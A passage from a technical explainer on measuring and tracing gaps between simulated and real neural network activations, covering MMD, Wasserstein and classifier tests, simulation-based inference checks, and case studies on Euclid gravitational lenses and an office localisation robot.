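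It also needs a lot of data. The covariance matrix of a 512-unit layer has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 1,000 inputs. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, warn that FID is biased in small samples and that the bias depends on the image generator being tested. Comparing two simulators by FID can therefore be misleading even with the same number of images from each.

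### Wasserstein and Gromov–Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the simulated activation vectors would have to move to become the real ones:

$$W = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\lVert x-y\rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of matching the two sets. In the example, the best plan moves −1 to −3 and 1 to 3, a distance of 2 for every input. (A common variant squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end.)

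With complete data, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With samples from a large layer, it can be very inaccurate. If 512 independent units each have a standard deviation of 1, two inputs from the same domain are typically 32 apart. Even with 1,000 inputs per set and no gap between the domains, most pairs in the best matching are more than 28 apart. Exact matching is also slow, since the time grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

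The sliced Wasserstein distance is much faster to compute. It projects both sets onto many random lines, matches the projected points on each line by sorting, and averages the results. As Bischoff and colleagues explain, it is weak at detecting differences confined to a few directions. In a 512-unit layer, projecting onto a random line typically preserves only about 4% of a shift in one direction.

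The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares distances within each set instead of distances between the sets. In its simplest form, it is

$$GW = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big|d(x_i,x_k)-d(y_j,y_l)\big|\,\gamma_{ij}\gamma_{kl},$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the matching that pairs simulated input $i$ with real input $j$. In the example, the two simulated values are 2 apart and the two real values are 6 apart, a difference of 4. Two inputs chosen at random from one domain have different values half the time, so the result is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$.

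This distance works even if the vectors come from layers of different sizes, so it is useful for comparing two networks. When comparing domains within one network, however, it cannot detect a constant shift in the activations, and neither can CKA.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The MMD compares the averages of many features of the activations. If the only feature is the value $x$ itself, the MMD equals the centroid distance, which is 0 in the example. Adding $x^2$ as a second feature gives averages of (0, 1) for the simulated inputs and (0, 9) for the real ones. A kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two activations, lets the MMD compare infinitely many features without calculating any of them.

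Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD as the largest difference in average value that any function in a certain class can have between the two distributions. The kernel determines the class. With kernel $k$, the squared MMD is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are simulated inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are real ones. For the example, let $k = \exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs.

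| Pairs | Distances, each for half the pairs | Kernel values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated–simulated | 0 and 2 | 1 and 0.135 | 0.568 |
| Real–real | 0 and 6 | 1 and almost 0 | 0.500 |
| Simulated–real | 2 and 4 | 0.135 and 0.0003 | 0.068 |

The squared MMD is $0.568 + 0.500 - 2 \times 0.068 = 0.93$.

These averages include each input's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and raises the result. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate that leaves out these self-pairs. Leaving them out makes almost no difference with 1,000 inputs per domain and lowers the result to 0.92 with 100. But if the engineer had recorded only four inputs, at −1, 1, −3 and 3, the result would fall from 0.93 to about −0.0003, so almost all of the apparent gap would come from the self-pairs.

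The MMD also depends on the kernel's width, $\sigma$. A more general kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the example uses $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 10$, all the inputs look similar and the squared MMD is only 0.004. With a very small $\sigma$, almost all distinct activation vectors look completely different, and the unbiased estimate is again close to 0. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the median distance between all the simulated and real inputs together. An engineer should report the width, because MMD values from different kernels aren't comparable.

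### Domain classifiers and the proxy A-distance

A domain classifier predicts whether an activation vector came from a simulated or a real input. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a procedure in which the engineer labels every vector by domain, shuffles the vectors, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the domains are identical, the accuracy should be near 50%.

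The proxy A-distance rescales the held-out error $\epsilon$:

$$\hat d_A = 2(1-2\epsilon).$$

The proxy A-distance is 0 if a classifier trained to tell simulated from real activations is right half the time, and 2 if it is always right. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) estimates it with both a linear classifier and a small neural network, and traces the measure to 2006 work by Ben-David and colleagues.

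The choice of classifier can change the proxy A-distance. In the example, the best single threshold classifies every value above 2 as real. This correctly classifies all the simulated inputs and half of the real ones, so the error is 25% and the distance is 1. A classifier that can use the absolute value makes no errors, so the distance is 2.

A low result may therefore mean only that the classifier was too weak or had too little data. Bischoff and colleagues compared a mixture of normal distributions with a single normal distribution fitted to it. The best possible accuracy was 65%, but a neural network with too few training examples or hidden units got only about 50%.

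Conversely, a strong classifier can find almost any difference if the layer is large, because it can add up small shifts across many units. Suppose $D$ independent, normally distributed units each shift by $\delta$ standard deviations. The best possible accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{D}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With a shift of only a quarter of a standard deviation per unit, the accuracy is 55% for one unit, 89% for 100 units and 99.8% for 512.

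A classifier's accuracy can also fail to distinguish good imitations from poor ones. Bischoff and colleagues made two statistical models of the handwritten digit 1 from MNIST. One produced visibly better digits, but a classifier separated both models' digits from the real ones with 100% accuracy.

As with maps, it helps to compare real data with other real data. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with vectors that an encoder produced from the logs of self-driving cars, all running the same software version. A classifier could tell one week from another in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and one region from another in the same week with 66.5% accuracy.

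Lu and colleagues also prove that, with equal numbers of inputs from each domain, twice the accuracy minus 1 is a lower bound on the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability that an input's activations fall in a given region of activation space. An accuracy of 66.5% means that, apart from sampling error, the share of inputs in some region differs by at least 33 percentage points between the two domains.

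### A drone study with two measures

In *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to avoid obstacles using a single colour camera. They filmed ten scenes, rebuilt them with Gaussian splatting and trained the policy in nine of them. The drone's camera was a different model from the one that filmed the scenes, so its images had different colours, exposure and lens distortion. To reduce this gap, the team used adversarial domain adaptation with a few minutes of video from the drone's camera.

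Huang and colleagues used nearest-neighbour separability to compare simulated and real activation vectors from the policy's image encoder. The index was 0.06 for the baseline and 0.17 after domain randomisation. These values are hard to interpret because they describe a lower index as better mixing, but take 0.06 to indicate a lack of shared features. They also cite a paper on the Thornton index without saying how they scaled their version.

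On the usual scale, 0.06 would mean that 94% of the images had a nearest neighbour from the other domain, which is implausible unless the images were closely paired. If 0 instead means chance and 1 means full separation, the two values correspond to 0.53 and 0.585 on the usual scale, so both sets, including the baseline, would be fairly well mixed. If the scale is reversed so that low values mean separation, domain randomisation brought the domains closer, but the paper reports that it separated them more clearly. No scaling fits all of the paper's statements, so the numbers are weak evidence about the gap.

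For the second, clearer measure, the team altered the images' appearance to create five visual environments, then trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) to identify the environment from the activation vector.

| Training scheme | Accuracy in telling the environments apart |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 91% |
| Domain randomisation | 71% |
| Adversarial domain adaptation | 54% |
| Both | 40% |

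Adaptation had aligned only the unaltered simulated images with real ones, so the fall to 54% suggests that the encoder also became less sensitive to other changes in appearance. With equal numbers of images from each environment, guessing would be right only 20% of the time, so even the last encoder retained some information about the environment, and a more flexible classifier might have found more. Accuracy would also fall if the encoder lost information in general, including where the obstacles are, so this result needs to be interpreted alongside the flight results.

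The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real flights and 9 of 10 simulated ones. The real failures happened mainly because air from the propellers made foliage sway, an effect the simulator did not model. Comparing still frames would probably miss this, because a leaf that has moved looks like any other leaf.

### Sample size and permutation tests

For the centroid distance, it is simple to correct for sample size. With $n$ simulated and $m$ real inputs, subtract the amount expected by chance:

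$$\lVert c_{\text{sim}}-c_{\text{real}}\rVert^2 - \frac{\text{Tr}\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{sim}}}{n} - \frac{\text{Tr}\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{real}}}{m}.$$

In the earlier case of 512 units with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 inputs per set, the correction is 10.24, equal to the squared distance expected without a gap. Leaving out the self-pairs corrects the same bias in the MMD.

Bischoff and colleagues tested how sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD and a classifier are affected by sample size and the number of dimensions. With 50 samples per set, none of them could reliably distinguish a two-dimensional mixture from a single normal distribution, but all gave stable results with 1,000. They also shifted one dimension by one standard deviation and added more and more unshifted dimensions, up to 1,000. With 10,000 samples per set, only the classifier consistently detected the shift. No measure is best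 in every case, so it makes sense to report a classifier together with a distance.

A permutation test, the label-shuffling test described earlier for maps, works with any of these measures. If $K$ of $B$ shuffles give a result at least as large as the one from the true labels, the p-value is $(K+1)/(B+1)$.

For the MMD, the program needs to calculate the kernel values only once, because shuffling changes only which values it averages together. For a classifier, it can keep the trained model and shuffle the labels of the held-out inputs. If the inputs are paired, it should swap the labels within pairs.

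The four inputs at −1, 1, −3 and 3 show why a permutation test is necessary. They can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. The true division has a squared MMD of 0.93, including self-pairs. Putting −3 and −1 in one set and 1 and 3 in the other gives 1.07, and the remaining division gives 0.80. Two of the three values are at least 0.93, so the exact p-value is 0.67. A value of 0.93 is no evidence of a gap here, although it would be overwhelming evidence with 1,000 independent inputs per domain.

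A small p-value doesn't mean the gap is large. In a test by Lu and colleagues on artificial data, a classifier reached 53.1% accuracy with a slight shift and 64.9% with a much larger one, but both results had a p-value of 0.012, the smallest their number of shuffles allowed.

*Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) likewise warns against treating accuracy as a p-value. An accuracy of 60% on 20 held-out inputs could easily be luck (p = 0.25). An accuracy of 51% on 20,000 inputs is strong evidence of a difference (p = 0.002), but the difference may be too small to matter. A report should therefore give the measure, its uncertainty, its value when real data is compared with other real data, and the p-value.

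### Detecting a wrong simulator in science

Scientists often use simulators to infer causes from data, such as an infection rate from case counts. In simulation-based inference, they run the simulator with many parameter values, train a network to recover those values from the simulator's output, and then give the network real data. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that such networks can give biased or overconfident answers if the real data show patterns absent from the simulations.

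Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, use the MMD as a warning. Their system has two parts. A summary network compresses a dataset into a short vector $h(x)$, and an inference network turns that vector into a probability distribution $q$ over the parameters $\theta$. They train both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta \mid h(x))\big] + \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2\big[h(x),\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big].$$

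The first term rewards accurate estimates. The second pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution, which makes unusual summaries easier to spot. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

After training, they measure the MMD between simulated and real summaries. To set the alarm threshold, they repeatedly draw as many simulated datasets as there are real ones and calculate the MMD between each draw and a large simulated reference set. A threshold that only 5% of these MMDs exceed gives a false alarm rate of 5%. They include self-pairs in the MMD estimate because there is often only one real dataset, and the unbiased estimate, which excludes self-pairs, would then divide by zero.

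One experiment simulated reaction times in a psychological task and replaced 10% of them with unusually fast or slow responses. It measured error by comparing the network's answer with that of a slower, standard statistical method.

| Replaced responses | MMD of the summaries | Error in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Fast and slow | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Fast | 2.68 | 2.66 |

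Here a larger MMD went with a larger error, but this was not always true. In another experiment, a network learned to infer the handwriting style of the digits 0 to 4 and then received 5 to 9. The MMD rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, and the errors also rose sharply. But when the network had no information about which digit it was given, the digit 9 had the highest MMD and the lowest error of the five new digits. The MMD was good at detecting that the digits were new, but it did not rank them by the size of the network's error.

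The size of the summary also matters, because a summary that preserves more information can reveal more faults in the simulator but also gives them more ways to affect the answer. Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to estimate two averages from 100 noisy observations, a task for which two summary numbers are enough. A network with two summary numbers could detect a wrong assumption about the likely averages, but not that the observations were more spread out than in the simulator or that some came from a different distribution. A network with four detected both of these faults, but they caused larger errors in its estimates, while they hardly affected the estimates from the smaller network.

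*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) makes the same point about galaxy surveys, where an observation can lie outside the simulated range before compression but inside it afterward. Finding no gap in one layer's activations is therefore not evidence that the simulator is right.

Schmitt and colleagues also applied the test to German COVID-19 data from March and April 2020. They found the real data well within the simulated range and concluded that the epidemic model was adequate for that period. But the data were a single time series, and with one series the test detected three deliberately faulty models 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time, so it could have missed a fault like the last one more than a third of the time. With five series, it detected all three almost every time. The typical MMD for the correct model also fell from 3.70 with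 one series to 1.66 with five, so the threshold has to be computed with the same number of datasets as the real sample.

Some later methods don't rely on learned summaries. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests starting with histograms to check that the real data fall within the simulated ranges. It then recommends training a model to estimate how probable the data are under the simulator. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) uses such an estimate as a test. A network learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the simulator's output, and the p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a lower density than the real one.

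This test doesn't depend on what a summary network preserves, but it needs a good estimate of the density, which is difficult to get for data with very many dimensions. Chatha and colleagues check the estimate with a domain classifier. If the classifier can distinguish the simulator's output from samples generated by the density model, they treat the test's result with caution.

An unusual summary may also matter less than the inference network's inability to handle it. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) describes a test on 100 real radio measurements with a simulator known to be wrong. Refining the estimates after training made them fit the measurements much better. The paper suggests that the summary network generalised better to unfamiliar data than the inference network. If so, retraining the inference network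 could recover some of the lost accuracy even if the activation gap remains.

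## Tracing a separated region to a fault in the simulator

Once an engineer has confirmed that simulated and real activations differ, the next task is to find what in the simulator causes the difference. The procedure has five steps:

1. Select a region of the map where the domains separate.
2. Look at the inputs in that region next to similar inputs from the other domain.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
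4. Change that one factor and nothing else.
5. Measure the gap again.

Two published cases, one from astronomy and one from robotics, follow most of this procedure. In both, the evidence is weakest at the last two steps.

### The Euclid search for gravitational lenses

A strong gravitational lens is a massive galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs, several images or a complete circle, called an Einstein ring. Such lenses are useful for measuring dark matter, but they are rare. In the first data release from Euclid, a European space telescope, neural networks, volunteers and experts searched about 1.09 million galaxies and found 497 likely lenses. Too few Euclid lenses were known beforehand to train the networks, so researchers trained them on simulated lenses.

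*From simulations to sky* (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025) used the 497 real lenses to check one of these networks, a version of the galaxy classifier Zoobot. The network was trained on real Euclid images of galaxies with artificial arcs added, so the sky, the camera noise and the foreground galaxy were all genuine. As Lines and colleagues point out, any peculiarity in the simulated images therefore has to lie in the arcs or in the choice of galaxies that received them.

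| Measure | Simulated lenses | Real lenses |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9991 | 0.9409 |
| Best F1 score | 0.993 | 0.374 |
| Purity when the network finds 50% of lenses | 100% | 24% |
| Purity when the network finds 90% of lenses | 100% | 3% |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a random lens a higher score than a random non-lens. Purity is the share of selected objects that are lenses, and completeness is the share of all lenses that the network selects. F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and completeness, here at the cut-off that gives the highest F1.

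Most of the fall in F1 seems to come from the rarity of lenses in the real test set, because F1 depends on how common lenses are. The simulated test set had about three lenses for every non-lens, while the real one had about 270 non-lenses for every lens. The published purities imply that the network would also reach an F1 of at least 0.93 on real images if three quarters of them showed lenses. With that mix, calling every image a lens would score 0.86.

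AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix of lenses and non-lenses. The chance that a random non-lens outranks a random lens rose from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 17, which is still a large gap.

The word "lens" also means different things in the two sets. A simulated lens is a lens by construction, even if its arcs are too faint for anyone to recognise, while a real one is an object that experts graded as a definite or probable lens from its image, usually without a confirming spectrum. Some of the real lenses may therefore be false, which would lower the network's score. But the real set also leaves out lenses that both the networks and the experts missed, which would raise it. For this reason, Lines and colleagues warn that the comparison is not like for like.

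### Real lenses between simulated lenses and non-lenses

To look for the cause, Lines and colleagues recorded activations from the layer just before the readout in the network trained on simulated lenses. They made a joint UMAP of simulated lenses, real lenses and real non-lenses, and plotted 400 random points from each class. The real lenses lay between the simulated lenses and the real non-lenses.

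Bright, complete Einstein rings were at one extreme of the map, along with many simulated lenses but few real ones. Most real lenses had less complete rings and often fainter arcs. Experts tended to give the top grade to the real lenses closest to the simulated ones, and the second grade to those closest to the non-lenses. Lines and colleagues concluded that the simulations were too idealised, which explained part of the difference in performance.

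The intermediate position is weak evidence for this conclusion, even apart from the unreliability of distances in a UMAP plot. Training had made this layer separate simulated lenses from non-lenses. A real lens with an uncertain classification would tend to land between the two groups whatever the cause of the uncertainty, so its position adds little to the scores. The images themselves are more informative because they suggest what that cause is.

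The map also showed a small, separate cluster of real lenses that the overall scores could not reveal. Lines and colleagues looked at the images and found that these lenses were edge-on disc galaxies. On average, they lay closer to the non-lenses than to the other lenses. The simulated lenses were mostly luminous red galaxies, which are large and old, whereas the real sample included 30 to 40 disc galaxies acting as lenses.

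The map therefore led to two hypotheses. The simulated arcs may be too bright and complete, in which case the remedy is to make them fainter and more broken. The simulator may also leave out disc galaxies, which could be remedied by adding arcs to images of disc galaxies. Fixing the arcs would not necessarily help with the edge-on discs, because that problem is about which objects are simulated.

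### Retraining with real lenses

The drop in performance could also have come from the non-lenses. Before the data release, the non-lenses used for training were hand-picked and included many spiral and ring galaxies, whereas the real test used random objects. Lines and colleagues distinguished the two explanations by adding real lenses and real non-lenses to the training data separately.

Adding the real lenses increased the share of lenses that astronomers could expect to find in the full survey by roughly 20%, assuming that people can inspect the million highest-ranked images. Adding the real non-lenses increased that share by only 5–10%, which suggests that the main problem was the network's failure to recognise true lenses.

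| Training data | Best F1 on real test images |
|---|---|
| Simulated lenses and earlier non-lenses | 0.374 |
| Real lenses and non-lenses from the new data | 0.512 |
| Both | 0.651 |

The amount of data is unlikely to explain the improvement from the real lenses. After rotating each image, Lines and colleagues had 1,548 training images of real lenses, compared with about 11,800 of simulated ones, but the network trained only on real lenses still did better than the one trained on simulated lenses.

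These results support the idea that the simulated lenses lacked something, but they don't show what. Adding real lenses changes the brightness of the arcs, the completeness of the rings and the types of galaxy at once. It also teaches the network which objects experts call lenses, so part of the gain may come from learning the experts' definition. To test whether the arcs were at fault, one could simulate fainter and less complete arcs on the same galaxies, retrain on those simulations alone and test on the same real images. A second set of simulations, with the original arcs on disc galaxies, would test whether the galaxy types were at fault.

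More realistic arcs might not help. Lines and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training on a larger share of faint lenses increased misclassification. A network can learn what a lens looks like from clear examples, but very faint ones may lead it to rely on irrelevant details.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the main test set had only 110 lenses. Lines and colleagues found that results varied more across five different sets of test lenses than across training runs with different random starting points.

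### Later evidence from Euclid

*Learning machine learning* (Vincken, Lines and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much larger search by Euclid astronomers. Five networks ranked about 68 million galaxies, leading to more than 15,000 lens candidates. The networks shared a pool of simulated and real training images.

Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing deep-learning models*, studied one of the five separately, changing one part of its training at a time and testing every version on the same images. Leaving out the initial training on simulations reduced a measure of precision at high completeness by 84% for a version that used only visible light, and by 75% for one that also used infrared. Simulated lenses can therefore be very useful even if they are imperfect. But leaving them out also removed about 10,000 examples of lenses, so the result doesn't show how much of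 the benefit came from the simulations' content and how much from having more data.

Vincken and colleagues offer an alternative to judging the members of a region by eye. They successfully fitted physical models to 7,963 of the candidates and compared each network's rankings with measured properties such as the Einstein radius (roughly, the size of the ring). Three of the networks ranked systems with a radius above about 1.5 to 2 arcseconds noticeably lower.

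Given that result, an engineer could check whether the simulations include enough large rings. But the other two networks ranked large systems highest, despite having access to the same pool of data, so the cause could instead be how each team selected or processed the images, or the design of the network. Most candidates also entered the catalogue because at least one network had ranked them highly, so a type of lens that all five networks miss would rarely appear in this comparison.

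### A robot in an office

The robot images in Sim2RealViz are easier to analyse because each real image is paired with a simulated image of the same view. Jaunet and colleagues trained a network to work out where a robot was and which way it was facing from one colour image and one depth image. They scanned a 22 by 22 metre office building and used the scan as the simulator, which gave them 60,000 training images. A physical robot then drove through the same building while a laser scanner recorded its true position, so the simulator could render the matching views.

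The tool displays a UMAP of the network's activations. Each point is an image, and its colour shows how far it is from its partner in the other domain. This is more useful than colouring by domain alone because it shows which pairs differ most. An analyst can select a cluster and see where in the building its images came from, then open any pair side by side.

Two further displays help find the part of the image responsible. One is a heatmap of feature distance. For each position in the last convolutional layer's grid, the tool compares the simulated list of activations $s$ with the real list $r$:

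$$D = \left(1-\frac{s\cdot r}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}\right)\times\sum_j |s_j-r_j|.$$

The first factor measures the difference in direction, and the second adds up the differences between individual activations. For the simulated and real mug in the earlier example, $D$ is about 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.17. If unit 3 had also been 0.2 for the real mug, $D$ would have been only about 0.002. Multiplying the two factors makes strong differences stand out but moderate ones easy to overlook.

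The tool can use the robot's position and the camera's geometry to project these heatmaps onto a floor plan. If a bicycle causes differences in fifty images taken from different angles, those differences add up at one place on the plan, which makes the bicycle much easier to find than in fifty separate heatmaps.

The other display tests whether a difference affects the output. The tool replaces a patch of the real image, 40 pixels wide and high, with the same patch from the simulated image, then runs the network again. Let $e(x)$ be the error in the predicted position for image $x$. The benefit of replacing patch $k$ is

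$$g_k = e(x^{\text{real}}) - e(x^{\text{real}}\text{ with simulated patch }k).$$

Suppose replacing a patch that contains a door reduces the error from 3 metres to 0.8 metres. The benefit is 2.2 metres, so something about the door's appearance was misleading the network. The tool tries 36 patches per image and can replace the colour and the depth separately to show which sensor is involved.

Feature distance can't show this, because the readout may not depend on the activations that differ. Patch replacement can create artificial edges, though, and replacing one patch at a time can miss a fault that spreads over several. Pasting in patches from a second real image of the same view would be a useful control for the edges.

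### The 15% brightness change

Jaunet and colleagues noticed that a network trained without any special measures placed many real images from the right half of the building in the left half, but placed the simulated versions correctly. They suspected that the network guessed a safe position near the middle when it could not recognise the view. To check, they gave it completely black images, and it always predicted the same position in the middle of the building.

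They then varied the brightness of the real images. Darkening those from the right-hand corridor moved the predictions further left. Brightening them by 15% moved the predictions to the right, closer to the true positions. Brightening all the real images improved overall performance by 1.5%.

This is a good one-factor test because the building, the robot's route and the network stayed the same. Raising and lowering the brightness moved the predictions in opposite directions, which is convincing evidence that brightness affects them. However, the small improvement suggests that most of the gap has other causes. A second network, trained with random changes in brightness, contrast and colour, still misplaced images from the right-hand corridor.

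The 1.5% may also slightly overstate the improvement, because Jaunet and colleagues found the adjustment by trying different settings on the real images and watching the results. Choosing the setting on one of the robot's two trips and measuring the improvement on the other would avoid this problem.

### Removing objects from the simulator

The floor plan of feature distances had several bright areas. One contained a bicycle that was there during the scan but not when the robot drove past. Another contained a fire extinguisher that the simulator rendered badly, and others contained moved furniture. In a separate case, the network made an error because a door that was open in the simulator was closed in the real building.

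Jaunet and colleagues used 3D modelling software to remove the objects responsible for two of the bright areas. They generated another 60,000 images from the edited simulator, trained a new network and drew the floor plan again. The largest differences were now spread more evenly over the building.

The paper gives no accuracy figure for the new network. Its closing remarks mention more robust localisation after changes to the simulator or the images, but the only improvement it quantifies is the 1.5% from the brightness filter. So the experiment shows a change in the heatmap, but it is unclear whether removing the objects helped the robot find its position.

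Even the change in the heatmap is hard to interpret, because the tool divides the values on each floor plan by that plan's largest value. Suppose four areas have differences of 10, 8, 2 and 2, which the tool rescales to 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If removing two objects reduces the first two differences to 2, all four areas become 1, but they would also become 1 if all four differences had risen to 20. The new network also has different weights, so even the unscaled differences would not be directly comparable.

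Measuring the new network's error on the real images, both overall and near the removed objects, would make the test stronger. So would training a control network on new images from the unedited simulator, since retraining alone can change both the heatmap and the accuracy. Both checks would have been practical, since generating the images took about half an hour and training took three to four hours on one graphics card.

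### Attributing map positions to individual units

Looking through images works best when a person can see the cause. FADEx, a 2026 method, instead estimates which features determine where a point lands on the map. In a map of activations, the features are the layer's units.

Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, approximate the map near each point with a linear formula. Let $a$ be an input's activation vector and $y$ its position on the map, and let $a_\ell$ and $y_\ell$ be the same for one of its neighbours. The method looks for a matrix $J$ such that

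$$y_\ell - y \approx J(a_\ell-a)$$

for all the neighbours, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Each column of $J$ shows how far, and in which direction, the point would move if one unit's activation increased slightly. Since the method needs only the original vectors and the finished map, it works with t-SNE and UMAP alike.

To get a single importance score per unit, FADEx finds the direction $v_1$ in activation space that moves the point most, with strength $\lambda_1$, and the next strongest direction $v_2$ at right angles to it, with strength $\lambda_2$. (These come from a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.) The importance of unit $j$ is

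$$\phi_j = |v_{1j}a_j| + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}|v_{2j}a_j|.$$

Suppose that, near the two mugs, increasing unit 1 by 1 moves a point 2 to the right, increasing unit 3 by 1 moves it 1 upwards, and changing unit 2 has no effect. The second term then has a weight of 1/2. For the real mug, the three units have activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and their scores are 0.8, 0 and 0.45. For the simulated mug, the activations are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and the scores are 0.9, 0 and 0.1.

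The map responds to unit 3 in exactly the same way for the simulated mug, but the unit scores much lower because the formula multiplies by the activation itself. If the simulator leaves something out, such as camera noise, the units that respond to it may be near zero for simulated images and get low scores. It is therefore important to calculate the scores for the real images as well, or to use the columns of $J$, which don't have this problem.

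Meneses and colleagues tested FADEx on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. For each photograph, they took a vector of 512 activations from the last convolutional layer of an image network, and they used t-SNE to map the vectors. Most photographs formed a cat group and a dog group, but some small clusters contained both animals. FADEx attributed the positions of the photographs in these mixed clusters to units that responded to wire fences and grids. It also traced a cat's position among the dogs to units that responded to its legs.

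Similarly, if a cluster of real images separated from the simulated ones because of units that respond to fences, an engineer could check whether the simulator has any fences. However, the method explains an image's position on the map, not the network's output. Meneses and colleagues write that the important features seem to match those the network uses for its decisions, but that this needs further investigation.

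A more basic problem is that FADEx could leave out the unit that separates the domains when they form completely separate clusters. FADEx uses only an input's neighbours, and in that case these may all come from the same domain. A unit that is always 0.2 in simulated images and always 0.9 in real ones doesn't vary among such neighbours, and FADEx discards units that hardly vary locally.

Meneses and colleagues recovered the right features in a test with three artificial clusters, each shifted in four of twelve features. But the shifted features also varied more within each cluster, which made them easier for a local method to find. For two well-separated groups, a safer first step is to compare each unit's average in the two groups, or to rank the units with a domain classifier, as Ma and colleagues did. FADEx is more useful for explaining variation within a cluster or where the domains partly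 overlap.

### Tuning a simulator automatically

A program could adjust the simulator until the activations match, without finding the cause of the mismatch. *Tuning simulated data for optimized neural network activation* (Taralova, 2020), a patent belonging to the self-driving car company Zoox, describes such a system.

The system runs matching real and simulated scenes through a network and records the activations of a chosen layer. In one version, it divides the region around an object into a grid and makes a histogram of the activations in each cell. A trained model compares the histograms and calculates how different the two scenes are. If the difference reaches a threshold, the system changes settings such as exposure, lens flare, image grain or material properties, then compares the scenes again. It stops when the difference falls below the threshold or when further changes barely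 reduce it.

The model that measures the difference learns from pairs of real images. Some pairs show the same object, some show similar objects or the same object from another angle, and some show different objects. These pairs give the result a meaningful scale, on which a simulated car and its real counterpart should ideally differ no more than two real images of the same car do.

Taralova argues that this approach saves computing power, because the simulated scenes don't have to look realistic to people as long as they produce similar activations. This is plausible, but a patent is not evidence that its method works.

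Automatic tuning can also hide a fault by introducing another one. Suppose a unit's activation is the image's brightness plus twice its noise level. A real image has a brightness of 5 and a noise level of 2, so the activation is 9. The simulator gets the brightness right but has no camera noise, so its activation is 5. Raising the simulated brightness to 9 makes the activations match, but the simulator now has the wrong brightness as well as the wrong noise.

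Comparing many units and several layers makes such a coincidence less likely, as does allowing only realistic values for each setting. The most direct safeguard is to measure the settings that can be measured, such as the real camera's noise and exposure, and tune only the rest. Even then, the result is specific to the network used for the comparison.

### Running a one-factor test

A region selected after looking at the map may show a pattern that is due to chance. One precaution is to choose the region using half of the scenes and check the pattern on the other half. Suppose 36 of the 40 real images in a region were taken at night, compared with 30% of all real images. If about 90% of the new images in that region were also taken at night, night is a promising lead. If only about 30% were, the pattern was probably due to chance.

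The next step depends on what the images have in common.

| Observation in the region | Possible cause | One change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Real images are darker than their partners | Wrong exposure or lighting | Adjust only the simulated brightness |
| An object appears in only one domain | Outdated scan | Add or remove that object |
| Real depth images have holes on shiny surfaces | Simulated depth camera is too perfect | Delete simulated readings on those surfaces |
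| The robot is in positions that never occur in simulation | Wrong physics | Run the same commands on both robots |
| Real examples include a type of object that the simulator lacks | Incomplete mix | Add that type and keep the rendering the same |

The fourth row needs a different kind of test because changing the images would not reveal a fault in the physics. *Physical AI* recommends sending the same sequence of commands to the simulated and physical robots and comparing their responses. It also warns that each kind of gap needs its own remedy, so the engineer should identify the kind before changing anything.

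When there are many possible causes, starting with a broad change is quicker. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) describes a robotics study in which rendered images formed a separate cluster from real ones. After the researchers used a video translation method to make the simulated images more realistic, the two sets overlapped. This suggests that the images' appearance caused most of the separation, but it doesn't show whether the lighting, the textures or something else was responsible. The engineer could then restore half of the original properties at a time. Four such tests are enough to find a single faulty property among 16.

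In the same study, an image's position on the map probably reflected both its appearance and the stage of the task. A test of a change in appearance should therefore use images from the same stage.

After changing the simulator, the engineer can measure the gap again with the same network or a retrained one. Keeping the network fixed and giving it images from the changed simulator takes less compute. If the gap shrinks, the factor contributed to it. To find out whether the change leads to a better model, the engineer has to retrain the network using the changed simulator. After retraining, a domain classifier's accuracy is easier to compare than raw distances, provided that the engineer also trains several control networks on the old simulator.

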